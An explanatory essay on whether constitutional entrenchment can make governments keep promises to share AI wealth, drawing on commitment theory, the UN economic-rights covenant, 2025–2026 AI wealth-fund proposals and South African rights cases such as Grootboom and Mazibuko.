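# Can a constitution bind future governments to share the wealth that AI creates?

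## What it takes to bind a future government

A constitution is the basic law of a state. It creates the offices of government and limits their powers, and in many countries it also lists things the state owes its citizens, such as schooling, health care or a pension. A simple majority of legislators can usually change an ordinary law, but changing a constitution tends to take more, such as a two-thirds vote, a referendum, the consent of the regions, or some combination of these. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when an ordinary majority cannot change it.

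Drafters could entrench a promise to share AI wealth in the same way. AI wealth means the income and assets from AI companies and automation, whether the state taxes or owns them or citizens hold them directly. The income may be very large, and companies, campaigners and legislators, including the sponsors of a 2026 bill in the United States, have proposed giving the public a share.

A government might sincerely promise every citizen a yearly payment out of AI wealth, but ten years later a different government may control the money. Its members never made the promise, and they would gain by spending the money on hospitals, debt payments or their own supporters instead. A promise is credible only if the people who must keep it will find it in their interest to do so, or if somebody can force them.

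### Why good promises go bad

Economists call a plan time inconsistent if it is best when a government makes it but no longer best when the government has to carry it out. The standard account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977), illustrates this with a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not build dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once there are houses on the plain, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build there, and the army's engineers build levees.

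Patents pose the same problem. The prospect of a patent draws money into research. But once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would never honour a patent.

The mathematics is short. Take two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). Because people look ahead, their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second depends on all that went before: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When period two arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government doing its best from there chooses π₂ so that

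$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0$$

The best plan, seen from the beginning, has one more term on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

That term is the value of what people did in period one because of what they expected in period two. The later government drops it because it can't change what people already did. The two plans coincide only when the term is zero.

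A government might promise people a share of AI wealth to get something in return. Workers might stop resisting automation, or voters might accept a tax break for data centres, because they expect a payment. Once they have done so, a later government would get nothing further in return for paying them.

The result was surprising because nobody in this model is greedy or short-sighted. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it is easy to see why citizens complain when a despot rules them or when their goals conflict. A later government that simply keeps the AI money is also easier to explain. Its goals differ from those of the government that made the promise, so it has a motive to break its word even where the original bargain still makes sense.

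Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier decisions. They propose binding policymakers to rules instead of letting them decide case by case. Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices, or those of one's successors, so that a promise holds. Entrenchment is one way to attempt it.

### A test for when a government will break its word

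Let B be what a government gains by breaking the promise: the money it can spend on other things, and the votes or favours that money buys. Let p be the chance that somebody blocks or punishes the breach. Let L be the loss that follows if they do, which might be a court order, a lost election, dearer borrowing, strikes or, at the extreme, removal from power. The government breaks the promise when

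**B > p × L**

If B is 40, p is 0.5 and L is 100, the expected loss is 50, which is more than B, so the government pays. If AI wealth then grows until B is 400 while p and L stay the same, the expected loss is still 50, and the government breaks its promise. Better courts would not be enough to prevent this, because even certain punishment (p = 1) would bring a loss of only 100. With p at 0.5, L would have to exceed 800. A safeguard that works for a modest payment can therefore fail for a large one, even if the law, the judges and the voters stay the same.

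L might grow with B. Suppose a court that catches the breach makes the government hand back everything it kept, and the scandal adds a further loss of 60, so that L equals B + 60. At B = 40, L is still 100. At B = 400, L is 460, and with p at 0.5 the expected loss is 230, far less than the 400 gained. The government would keep its word only if p were above roughly 0.87. If repayment were the whole penalty, the government would gain on average from breaking its promise whenever p was below 1, because getting caught would only return it to where it started.

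The formula is crude. It treats a government as a single calculating person and leaves out timing, though a minister who expects to be out of office in a year may not care about a loss that arrives in five. It still helps to show where entrenchment might work. A demanding amendment procedure makes it harder to repeal the promise lawfully. A government that wants the money must then gather a large coalition or break the constitution openly, and an open breach is easier for judges to block and for voters to notice. Entrenchment can therefore raise p, and perhaps L, but it does very little to B. A large shift to AI labour might change all three, as discussed later.

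### Why rulers obey constitutions at all

Courts are the usual explanation for why governments obey constitutions, but Levinson (2011) argues in *Parchment and Politics* that this leaves unexplained why people with money and guns obey judges who have neither. In the 1780s, James Madison, the main designer of the United States Constitution, likewise feared that written rights would be "parchment barriers", since real power lay with the majority and no outside enforcer could restrain it.

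One old reply is that a people binds itself on purpose. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) describes a long line of writers who see constitutions this way, as a society's protection against its own foreseeable bad decisions, and finds the comparison with Ulysses already in the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. Elster once leaned towards this view, but he writes in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks the remark is too stark but nearer the truth than the self-binding story, and points out that Ulysses constrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

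*Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds another objection. Ulysses already captained an obedient crew when he gave the order. A people writing a constitution has no such crew, and needs the constitution to become a body that can give orders.

The objection has practical consequences for AI wealth. A majority that entrenches a public share today mostly binds later voters, later ministers, and whoever owns the AI companies by then. Because these people did not choose the constraint, the idea of self-binding doesn't explain why they would keep it. The explanation has to come from what they stand to gain or lose.

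In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) study what binds a government through the case of a ruler who borrows. In 1617 James I of England raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year ended he paid the interest but refused to return the loan and made the lenders renew it. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

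A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast accept this but show that concern for reputation is not always enough. A king fighting a war for his throne cares little about the loans he might want in ten years' time. Kings also defaulted when a richer source of funds appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale.

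In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's side drove out James II and installed William III. Afterward, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, Parliament had the right to audit royal spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at his pleasure. North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement enforced itself. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II, so its threat to do it again was believable. In exchange for its new powers, Parliament also voted enough tax revenue to run the government and fight France. In terms of the test, the threat kept L high and the revenue lowered B, because a solvent king has less to gain from defaulting on his debts.

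Smaller measures also helped hold the government to its debts. Parliament reserved a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king no longer decided each year whether to pay. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loans, and if the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once. In 1698 the government set up a separate fund to cover any shortfall in the reserved taxes.

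Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. That lenders lent far more at lower rates suggests the government had become more trustworthy. But the figures come from one country, and they don't show which of the many changes after 1688 was responsible. Levinson also doubts that the theory explains why Parliament itself protected creditors, and cites the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that the credibility of British debt depended on who sat in Parliament and which coalitions they formed.

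That doubt matters a good deal for a public share of AI wealth. The English Crown's creditors could refuse to lend more, and their representatives could veto the budget. Citizens waiting for a payment usually have only a vote every few years.

Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rights by citizens as a coordination problem. No citizen can stop an official alone, and resisting is risky if others stay at home. Citizens' interests also differ. A government that cancels the payment for one region and doubles it for another gains supporters in the second, and the first may have to protest alone. On this account, officials respect limits only when doing so is in their own interest, which requires them to expect resistance from more people than those they have cheated.

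A written constitution can help by making it clear to everyone at the same time that a government has crossed a line. North and Weingast make this point about England, where the Revolution Settlement and the Declaration of Rights set out in advance the conduct that would trigger a king's removal. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that citizens can punish a breach together only if they share a standard of what counts as one. By that reasoning, a clause that fixes a sum and a date is easier to enforce than one that promises a "fair share", because every recipient knows at once when a payment is missed, whereas people can argue for years about what is fair.

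Levinson gathers these and other explanations into two conditions. The people who hold the power to decide must have interests in line with the promise, and the arrangement that gives them that power must be stable. Theorists tend to assume that the second condition holds. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, argue that elites in nineteenth-century Britain extended the vote to make a promise of redistribution believable, because poor voters would still have the vote after a mob had gone home. Levinson asks why elites who could cancel redistribution could not also cancel the vote. People too weak to protect redistribution directly may also be too weak to protect their right to vote.

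Levinson answers that institutions do sometimes become hard to change. Rival groups put up with rules they dislike because fighting over the rules would leave them worse off. Parties that expect to take turns in office restrain themselves so that the other side will do the same. People also spend time learning to use an existing system, which gives them a reason to keep it. Levinson suggests that these forces protect procedures and decision-making bodies better than they protect particular outcomes. If so, a clause that gives recipients a say over an AI fund may outlast a clause that only orders the fund to pay them.

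This account explains obedience mostly by self-interest. Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argues that some obedience comes from a sense of moral obligation to the community's settled decisions. That is plausible, and it would make a government keep complying a little longer than B > p × L predicts. It is hard to know how much that sense of obligation would matter if B were very large.

### The legal vocabulary

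Constitutions that promise material goods mostly do so through socioeconomic rights, such as rights to housing, health care, food, education and social security. Much of the legal language about these rights comes from a treaty, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since 1976. Article 2(1) commits each state to devote "the maximum of its available resources" to working progressively towards fulfilling these rights completely. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted those words in its *General comment No. 3* (1990). Such comments carry authority, but they do not bind national courts.

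**Progressive realization** is the duty to fulfil a right step by step, since few states could provide housing or health care to everyone at once. The Committee did not want governments to read this as permission to wait. States must move as quickly and effectively as they can, and must take the first deliberate, concrete steps within a reasonably short time of joining the treaty. The ban on discrimination applies from the first day.

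How much a state must do, and how quickly, depends on its **maximum available resources**. A poor state owes less than a rich one, although the UN Committee counts foreign aid as well as domestic money. Even in a recession a state must protect vulnerable people through low-cost, targeted programmes, and the Committee later added that a shortage of resources cannot by itself excuse doing nothing. Read literally, the phrase also means that if AI made a state much richer, the state's duties would grow without any change to the text.

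The **minimum core** is the basic level of each right that a state must meet before pursuing other priorities. A state where a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic schooling is presumed to be failing in its duties unless it can show otherwise. If it blames a lack of resources, it must show that it made every effort to use all the resources it had to meet these needs first.

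**Retrogression** is a step back from a level already reached, such as a cut to an existing benefit. The Committee did not forbid it outright, but a state that does so deliberately must justify it in light of all the Covenant rights and the full use of its resources. Of these doctrines, this one most directly addresses the worry about a later government, because it puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to stop paying.

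A right is **justiciable** if a court can enforce it on a claimant's behalf. According to the introduction to a Cambodian edition of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, many lawyers presumed for decades that socioeconomic rights were not justiciable. The Covenant's *Optional Protocol* (2008) lets individuals complain to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, but only against states that accept the Protocol. The Covenant does not expressly require states to let people sue in domestic courts, but the Committee's *General Comment 9* (1998) takes the view that a state offering no judicial remedy must justify the omission.

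**Judicial deference** is a court's practice of leaving a decision, especially one about budgets, to the elected branches. The treaty system has a similar practice. Under the United Nations' *Limburg Principles* (1987), a set of guidelines on the Covenant, each state chooses the means that suit it, subject to international review. Judges defer for respectable reasons, since they see one claimant at a time and do not raise the taxes. But deference lowers p. If ministers expect judges to accept any budget that looks reasonable, the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the pressure they already face from elections.

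None of the Covenant's rights fixes a share of wealth, not even the Article 15 right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which seems to fit AI. They describe a level of provision that rises with a country's means. A government with enormous AI wealth could meet the minimum core with a small part of it, cut no existing benefit, and keep the rest. A claimant who wanted more would have to persuade a court to decide how much of the national income counts as the "maximum" available, which is the kind of question judges prefer to leave to parliaments.

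## The AI wealth-sharing proposals of 2025 and 2026, and what protects them

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 for sharing AI wealth are based on ownership rather than socioeconomic rights. They would give the public shares in AI companies, held by the state or in personal accounts, and part of the returns.

The most fully drafted scheme is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced on 18 June 2026. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, and fill it with shares in AI companies. Sanders has published the full text, so anyone can work out what a later Congress would have to do to stop the money.

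### Half of every large AI company

The bill would amend the federal tax code to add a tax that companies pay in stock. A company would owe the tax if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services", defined as developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that also does other business would first have to split off its AI side, within 90 days, and only the AI side would pay.

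The tax requires a company to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury 50 per cent of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the U.S. Senate text also covers stock issued later. Whenever a company issues more stock, including to its own employees, it must issue an equal amount to the Treasury. Otherwise it could shrink the public's half by issuing shares to others. A company that hands over too little owes a penalty that brings its total to what it would have owed at a 60 per cent rate.

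### A thousand dollars a person

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the share prices of June 2026. Paying out 5 per cent a year gives

$$0.05 \times \$7\ \text{trillion} = \$350\ \text{billion}$$

That is about $1,030 each for roughly 340 million people. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the total payment would equal about 3 per cent of wages. If share prices halved, the payment would halve too.

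Finding $350 billion in cash would be hard. No payout may force the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so it would receive half of the dividends, and the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year between them. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms do not yet make a profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

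The fund's managers would not try to maximize the payment either. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, which their representatives could pursue even at the expense of profits. A commission that delayed a product to save jobs would be following the bill, but would probably reduce the dividend.

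### "In such manner as Congress may provide"

An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend public money on a stated purpose, usually for a year at a time. Congress normally passes one law to authorize a programme, often with a spending ceiling, and another to appropriate the money. It often appropriates less than it has authorized, and sometimes nothing.

The U.S. Senate bill takes only the first step. Each year an amount equal to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated", but no money leaves the fund for the public until Congress passes another law. The permitted uses range from direct payments to health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, "in such manner as Congress may provide". Congress could send everyone ten dollars and spend the rest on hospitals, or appropriate nothing, without breaking the law.

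Sanders's office writes that the bill "would guarantee" that AI's economic benefits improve everyone's lives, but the text gives no citizen a claim to any particular sum. The test B > p × L from the previous section hardly applies here, because a government that withheld the money would break no legal promise, and a court would have nothing to enforce.

Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have to pass a law every year to pay anything, so a deadlock would leave the AI money in the fund. Social Security, the federal pension system, by contrast pays benefits under a standing appropriation, so they continue unless Congress passes a law to cut them.

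The bill mostly protects the fund's principal, meaning its shares, and the people who manage it. Besides limiting sales, the bill bars the use of fund money to rescue failing companies. The president must choose commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, and no more than four of the seven may belong to one party. The president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules would make a quick presidential takeover of the fund harder, but they have gaps. All seven commissioners serve five-year terms that the bill doesn't stagger, so most of the seats could fall vacant at about the same time. Presidents have also challenged limits on removal in court, arguing that the Constitution lets them dismiss officials who carry out the law.

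Even without those gaps, the rules would not bind Congress, because they would be part of an ordinary statute that a later Congress could repeal with a majority in each house and the president's signature. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill, but a budget procedure called reconciliation lets many tax and spending changes pass by simple majority. Sanders could not fix this by adding a clause that required a two-thirds vote to sell the shares, because a later Congress could repeal that clause the same way.

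The temptation to do so would grow with the fund. If AI companies became ten times as valuable, 5 per cent would be $3.5 trillion a year, about half of what the federal government spent in 2025.

According to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), the bill had one sponsor and had not advanced since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. That was still true in mid-August. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

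The idea is much more popular than the bill's progress suggests. In June the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and 69 per cent supported it. Support was 64 per cent when the question mentioned Sanders. Tilo (2026) reported the results in July in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. The question was about acquiring the shares, so the results don't show how many supporters would protest if Congress later spent the income on something else.

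### Who would control the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026) sort schemes like this one by how much control they give citizens over the assets that earn the income. Their essay, *Controlling the capital after AGI*, is about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human work.

A universal basic income gives citizens the least control of the main options. The state pays everyone cash, and people influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote, and the state still collects dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each citizen income-earning assets, so dividends reach people without passing through the state. Trammell and Ho also include universal basic services, such as free housing and food, which differ from a basic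 income mainly in providing goods instead of cash. A sovereign wealth fund can pay for either, and Norway's oil fund pays for public services.

Trammell and Ho point out that a public fund voting its shares as one block might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of small shareholders. They also discuss the worry that cash payments might not last once people's labour is worth little.

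The scale is about control, but it also bears on how easily a government can go back on a promise. A government that holds the money can break its promise by simply not paying, but if citizens hold the assets, it has to take them away, and every account holder would notice.

The findings in the Sanders bill quote Elon Musk's call for "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". In the quoted passage, Musk doesn't say where the money would come from or propose a law to guarantee the cheques.

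**The Trump administration's fund.** In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury and Commerce departments 90 days to plan a sovereign wealth fund, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Orders Plan for a United States Sovereign Wealth* (2025). Patrick Schena, who studies such funds at Tufts University, found little progress by July 2026. The administration has instead struck 30 deals worth $27 billion for stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel, Schena writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Income from those stakes goes to the government and isn't set aside for any particular use.

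In June 2026 Trump extended the idea to AI companies and predicted that "the public will become very rich" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*). A later president could cancel the executive order with a signature. If the government acquires AI shares, it could spend the income as it liked unless Congress set a purpose for it, and Congress could later change that purpose.

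**OpenAI's stake and its Public Wealth Fund.** OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company. The talks were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) values the stake using a company valuation of $852 billion. At the payout rate in the Sanders bill, the stake would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 a person. OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would.

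Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. Prospect raises a more serious objection, that a government holding AI shares would have a strong incentive not to regulate AI companies aggressively. OpenAI might then benefit from lighter regulation even if the public never received a payment.

OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms and pass the returns to citizens. The Decoder observed that the paper left open how to finance it, and OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

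**Anthropic's capital accounts.** Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to proposing universal basic capital. The federal government already puts money into investment accounts for newborn children. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes making these accounts permanent and extending them, first to young adults and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Anthropic would also let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. They can currently hold only index funds, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow slowly and would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

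The findings in the Sanders bill list Anthropic as a supporter of a sovereign wealth fund. In the June framework, however, Anthropic names such funds and basic income only as options for a future of extreme unemployment, and writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate" specific policies for that future.

Congress could stop new deposits into the accounts at any time, or tax the balances. But the money already in an account belongs to its owner, and the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The accounts would therefore have some constitutional protection without a new amendment, though not for deposits the government had promised but not yet made.

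**Liam Byrne's dividend fund.** The British Labour MP Liam Byrne wants to expand the government's Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) describes a permanent fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help to create private value. He presents it as a bargain in which the dividend would give people a reason to accept the data centres Britain needs and to adopt AI at work. In a May poll by King's College London, only 7 per cent of the public expected the benefits of AI to be fairly shared.

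Such a bargain is time inconsistent, since a government has less reason to keep it once the data centres are running. Britain also has no single written constitution that could entrench the fund. Parliament can repeal any Act by a simple majority, so the word "permanent" can only express an intention.

| Scheme | Who would hold the shares | Legal form so far | Who could stop the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
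| Sanders bill | Federal fund | Bill in committee | Congress, by not appropriating money |
| Trump administration's fund | Federal government | Executive order asking for a plan | The president or Congress |
| OpenAI's 5 per cent stake | Federal government or personal accounts | Early talks | Congress, or the government as shareholder |
| Anthropic's accounts | Individual citizens | Policy paper building on existing accounts | Congress, for future deposits |
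| Byrne's dividend fund | UK public fund | Essay by an MP | Parliament, by simple majority |

No constitutional amendment appears in the accounts of these schemes, though someone may have proposed one elsewhere. A US amendment usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then approval by 38 of the 50 states. By mid-August the Sanders bill had no second sponsor.

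## South Africa: housing, water and a basic income claim

In 1996 South Africa wrote rights to housing, health care, food, water and social security into its constitution. Changing these rights requires the votes of two thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. People who think the government has violated them can go to court.

Section 26 gives everyone "the right to have access to adequate housing". Section 27 covers health care, food, water and social security, including "appropriate social assistance" for people who cannot support themselves and their dependants. Both sections require the state to take only "reasonable" measures "within its available resources", and both allow it to fulfil the rights step by step.

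Yacoob (2000) explained in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom*, the first major housing case, that the words "within its available resources" allow a state that is short of money to move towards the goal more slowly, and require judges to consider the shortage when deciding whether its measures are reasonable. The Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, had already relied on the phrase in 1997, when it refused to order kidney dialysis for a dying man whom a public hospital had turned away.

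The phrase leaves open who decides how much is available. If only the money in parliament's current budget counts, a government can reduce what the right guarantees by cutting the budget.

### Grootboom: a duty to plan, but no house on demand

Irene Grootboom lived in Wallacedene, a shack settlement outside Cape Town, where her family and her sister's family shared about twenty square metres. The settlement had no water or sewage services, and a quarter of its households had no income. Some residents had waited seven years for a subsidised house. In September 1998 a group of residents gave up waiting and began to build shacks on private land that officials had set aside for low-cost housing. The owner obtained an eviction order. In May 1999, at the start of the Cape winter and a day before the eviction was due, the authorities bulldozed and burnt their homes at the municipality's expense.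 The families camped on a sports field under plastic sheeting.

The High Court found the state's housing programme reasonable. It still ordered shelter for the children, along with their parents, because section 28 gives every child a right to shelter. In October 2000 the Constitutional Court disagreed on both points. Yacoob, writing for all eleven judges, objected that the order would give nothing to childless people in equal need, and that children might become "stepping stones to housing for their parents".

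The Human Rights Commission (a public watchdog) and a university law centre asked the Court to go further and hold that section 26, like the UN Covenant, contains a minimum core that entitled all the families to shelter. Yacoob declined to set a minimum. Some people need land, others need a building as well, and others need only a loan, so he did not see how to define a single minimum. The UN committee behind the idea had spent more than a decade reading governments' reports, and the Court had no comparable information. He left open the possibility that, with better evidence, a minimum core could help a court decide what was reasonable.

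The Court asked instead whether the state's measures were reasonable, an approach lawyers call reasonableness review. Judges check that a programme is coherent, that each level of government knows its task and has the money and staff for it, and that the plan covers emergencies as well as the long run. They do not consider whether the government could have chosen a better policy or spent the money more wisely. A programme fails if it excludes a significant part of society, and even a good one fails if officials carry it out badly. A programme may also fail if it improves average conditions but ignores the people in the worst need.

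The housing programme did well on most of these points. But builders were finishing about 22,000 houses a year in the Western Cape while demand grew by about 20,000, so the backlog would shrink by only about 2,000 a year. The Cape Town area alone had a shortage of 206,000 homes, which would take about a century to clear at that rate. Because the programme offered nothing in the meantime to people without shelter, the Court held that it did not satisfy section 26.

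The order was a declaration. It required the state to include relief for people in desperate need in its housing programme, but it set no deadline or budget and gave the claimants no right to shelter. The Court left monitoring to the Human Rights Commission.

On the day of the hearing in May 2000, government lawyers offered the families a site on the sports field with temporary waterproof structures, basic sanitation, water and refuse collection, and the families accepted. The government did not keep its word, so the families went back to court four months later, and on 21 September the Court ordered the municipality to provide basic services. This first breach came while the highest court in the country was still writing its judgment.

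The judgment changed national policy, though slowly. The government adopted an emergency housing programme in 2004. Irene Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

### Nevirapine: an order that named the thing

The claimants in *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) had a much more specific demand. They wanted wider access to nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby during birth. The government had been offered the drug free for five years but planned to supply it only at pilot sites, which would take a year to set up, according to the Constitutional Court Trust's *Minister of Health and Others v Treatment Action Campaign and Others*. Most pregnant women with HIV would have gone without it. In August 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a movement of HIV activists, sued the national health minister and the health ministers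 of every province except the Western Cape.

The High Court found that the government had acted unreasonably by withholding the drug from public patients whose doctors thought they needed it, and by setting no timetable for a national programme. The Constitutional Court of South Africa restated these findings in its own judgment.

On appeal, the Constitutional Court applied the test from Grootboom. According to *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, a case summary by ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the limits on the drug excluded women whom the programme could reasonably have included. The Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available in hospitals and clinics, provide counsellors, and take reasonable steps to extend testing and counselling across the public health service. It again refused to recognise a minimum core, this time for health care.

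Some provinces were slow to comply, and the campaign began contempt proceedings over Mpumalanga. But by 2011, a national survey found that fewer than 3 per cent of infants born to infected mothers had HIV a few weeks after birth, compared with roughly a quarter when mothers get no treatment. Much of that improvement came from better drug combinations adopted later, so it cannot all be credited to the ruling.

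Several things made this order easier to enforce than the one in Grootboom. A patient or nurse could tell whether a clinic had the drug. The government had already chosen nevirapine for its own programme and could get it free, although testing and counselling cost money. A large, organised movement was ready to return to court. In terms of the test B > p × L, the government had little to gain by holding out (a low B), and the movement made it likely that somebody would catch and punish a breach (a high p).

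The Court also ordered the state to spend money in *Khosa* (2004), when it extended social grants to permanent residents who were not citizens. The extension cost at most R672 million a year, on a grants bill of R26.2 billion. Neither case shows how the Court would treat a claim that would increase the bill by half.

### Mazibuko: no fixed quantity of water

Johannesburg gave each household in Phiri, part of the township of Soweto, 6 kilolitres of free water a month. The city also installed prepaid meters, which cut off the supply when the free water ran out unless the household bought more. Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents challenged both the allowance and the meters (Constitutional Court of South Africa, 2009).

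Six kilolitres a month is about 200 litres a day, or 25 litres each for a household of eight and 12.5 litres each for sixteen people sharing a tap. The High Court ordered 50 litres per person per day. On the first appeal, *City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko* (Streicher, 2009) reduced this to 42 litres for residents registered as poor, until the city had rewritten its policy. A household of eight would then have received about 10 kilolitres a month. The appeal judges also declared the meters unlawful but gave the city two years to legalise them.

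The Constitutional Court overturned both rulings in October 2009. In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg*, the Court's first interpretation of the right to "sufficient" water, O'Regan (2009) refused to set an amount. She reasoned that section 27 requires the state to take reasonable steps within its means, so a claimant cannot demand a set amount at once. She also thought that what counts as sufficient changes with circumstances, and that elected bodies are better placed than judges to set a figure and revise it. She found the city's allowance reasonable. The Court also rejected every objection to the meters, including the argument that they were retrogressive. Activists were dismayed, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*.

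After going through three courts, the residents had no enforceable right to a set number of litres, but O'Regan thought they had still gained something by suing. The city kept amending its water policy during the litigation, and she attributed this to its having to defend it in court, which had shone "a bright, cold light on the policy". That benefit is real, but it depends on a government that is willing to change a policy when its flaws are exposed.

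### The argument over a minimum core

The South African legal scholar David Bilchitz has long criticised the Court for not first saying what a right requires. Without that, he argues, a judge cannot tell whether a measure is a reasonable way to achieve the right. He wants courts to identify the most urgent interests, those that must be met for people to survive, and require the state to meet them before it spends on less pressing things.

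A minimum core would also make it easier to sue. Under reasonableness review, a poor claimant has to challenge a whole programme with evidence about budgets, staffing and alternatives, most of which the government holds. Under a minimum core, she would only have to show that she had no shelter or too little water, and the government would then have to explain why. *South Africa's evolving jurisprudence on socio-economic rights* (Liebenberg) opens by quoting the view that "certain fundamental human needs should be non-negotiable". Twenty years later, Majiedt (2022), a serving member of the Constitutional Court, still described the Court's path as deferential and pointed to its reluctance to define core obligations.

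Defenders of reasonableness review answer that judges would set the minimum badly, since an amount of water that suits a household with its own tap may be wrong for a village with a well. A fixed minimum can also go out of date, or become the most that any government provides. The defenders argue that their test does constrain governments. In Mazibuko, O'Regan wrote that a government must show what research it did, what alternatives it considered and why it chose its policy, and must keep reviewing it. The state lost both Grootboom and the nevirapine case under reasonableness review.

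These cases suggest that the standard works better for identifying people whom a programme leaves out than for judging whether the programme gives enough. Grootboom and the Treatment Action Campaign complained of exclusion, and both won. Mazibuko complained that the amount of free water was too small, and lost. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, recognises a right to a subsistence minimum. This difference matters for a promise to share AI wealth, because a government could include every citizen and still pay very little.

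### A monthly grant that the government could shrink

The Social Relief of Distress grant has probably brought a court closer to ruling on a basic income than any other programme has. The government created it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to pay R350 a month (about $20) to unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. South Africa's other grants do little for people of this age unless they are disabled or caring for children. The grant is not a universal basic income, because only people with very little money qualify, but campaigners want to turn it into one.

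The government initially ran the grant under disaster powers. In August 2021 it introduced an income limit of R595 a month but applied it only in appeals. In April 2022 it moved the grant into ordinary social assistance law, under new rules that cut the limit to R350 and required people to apply online. Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

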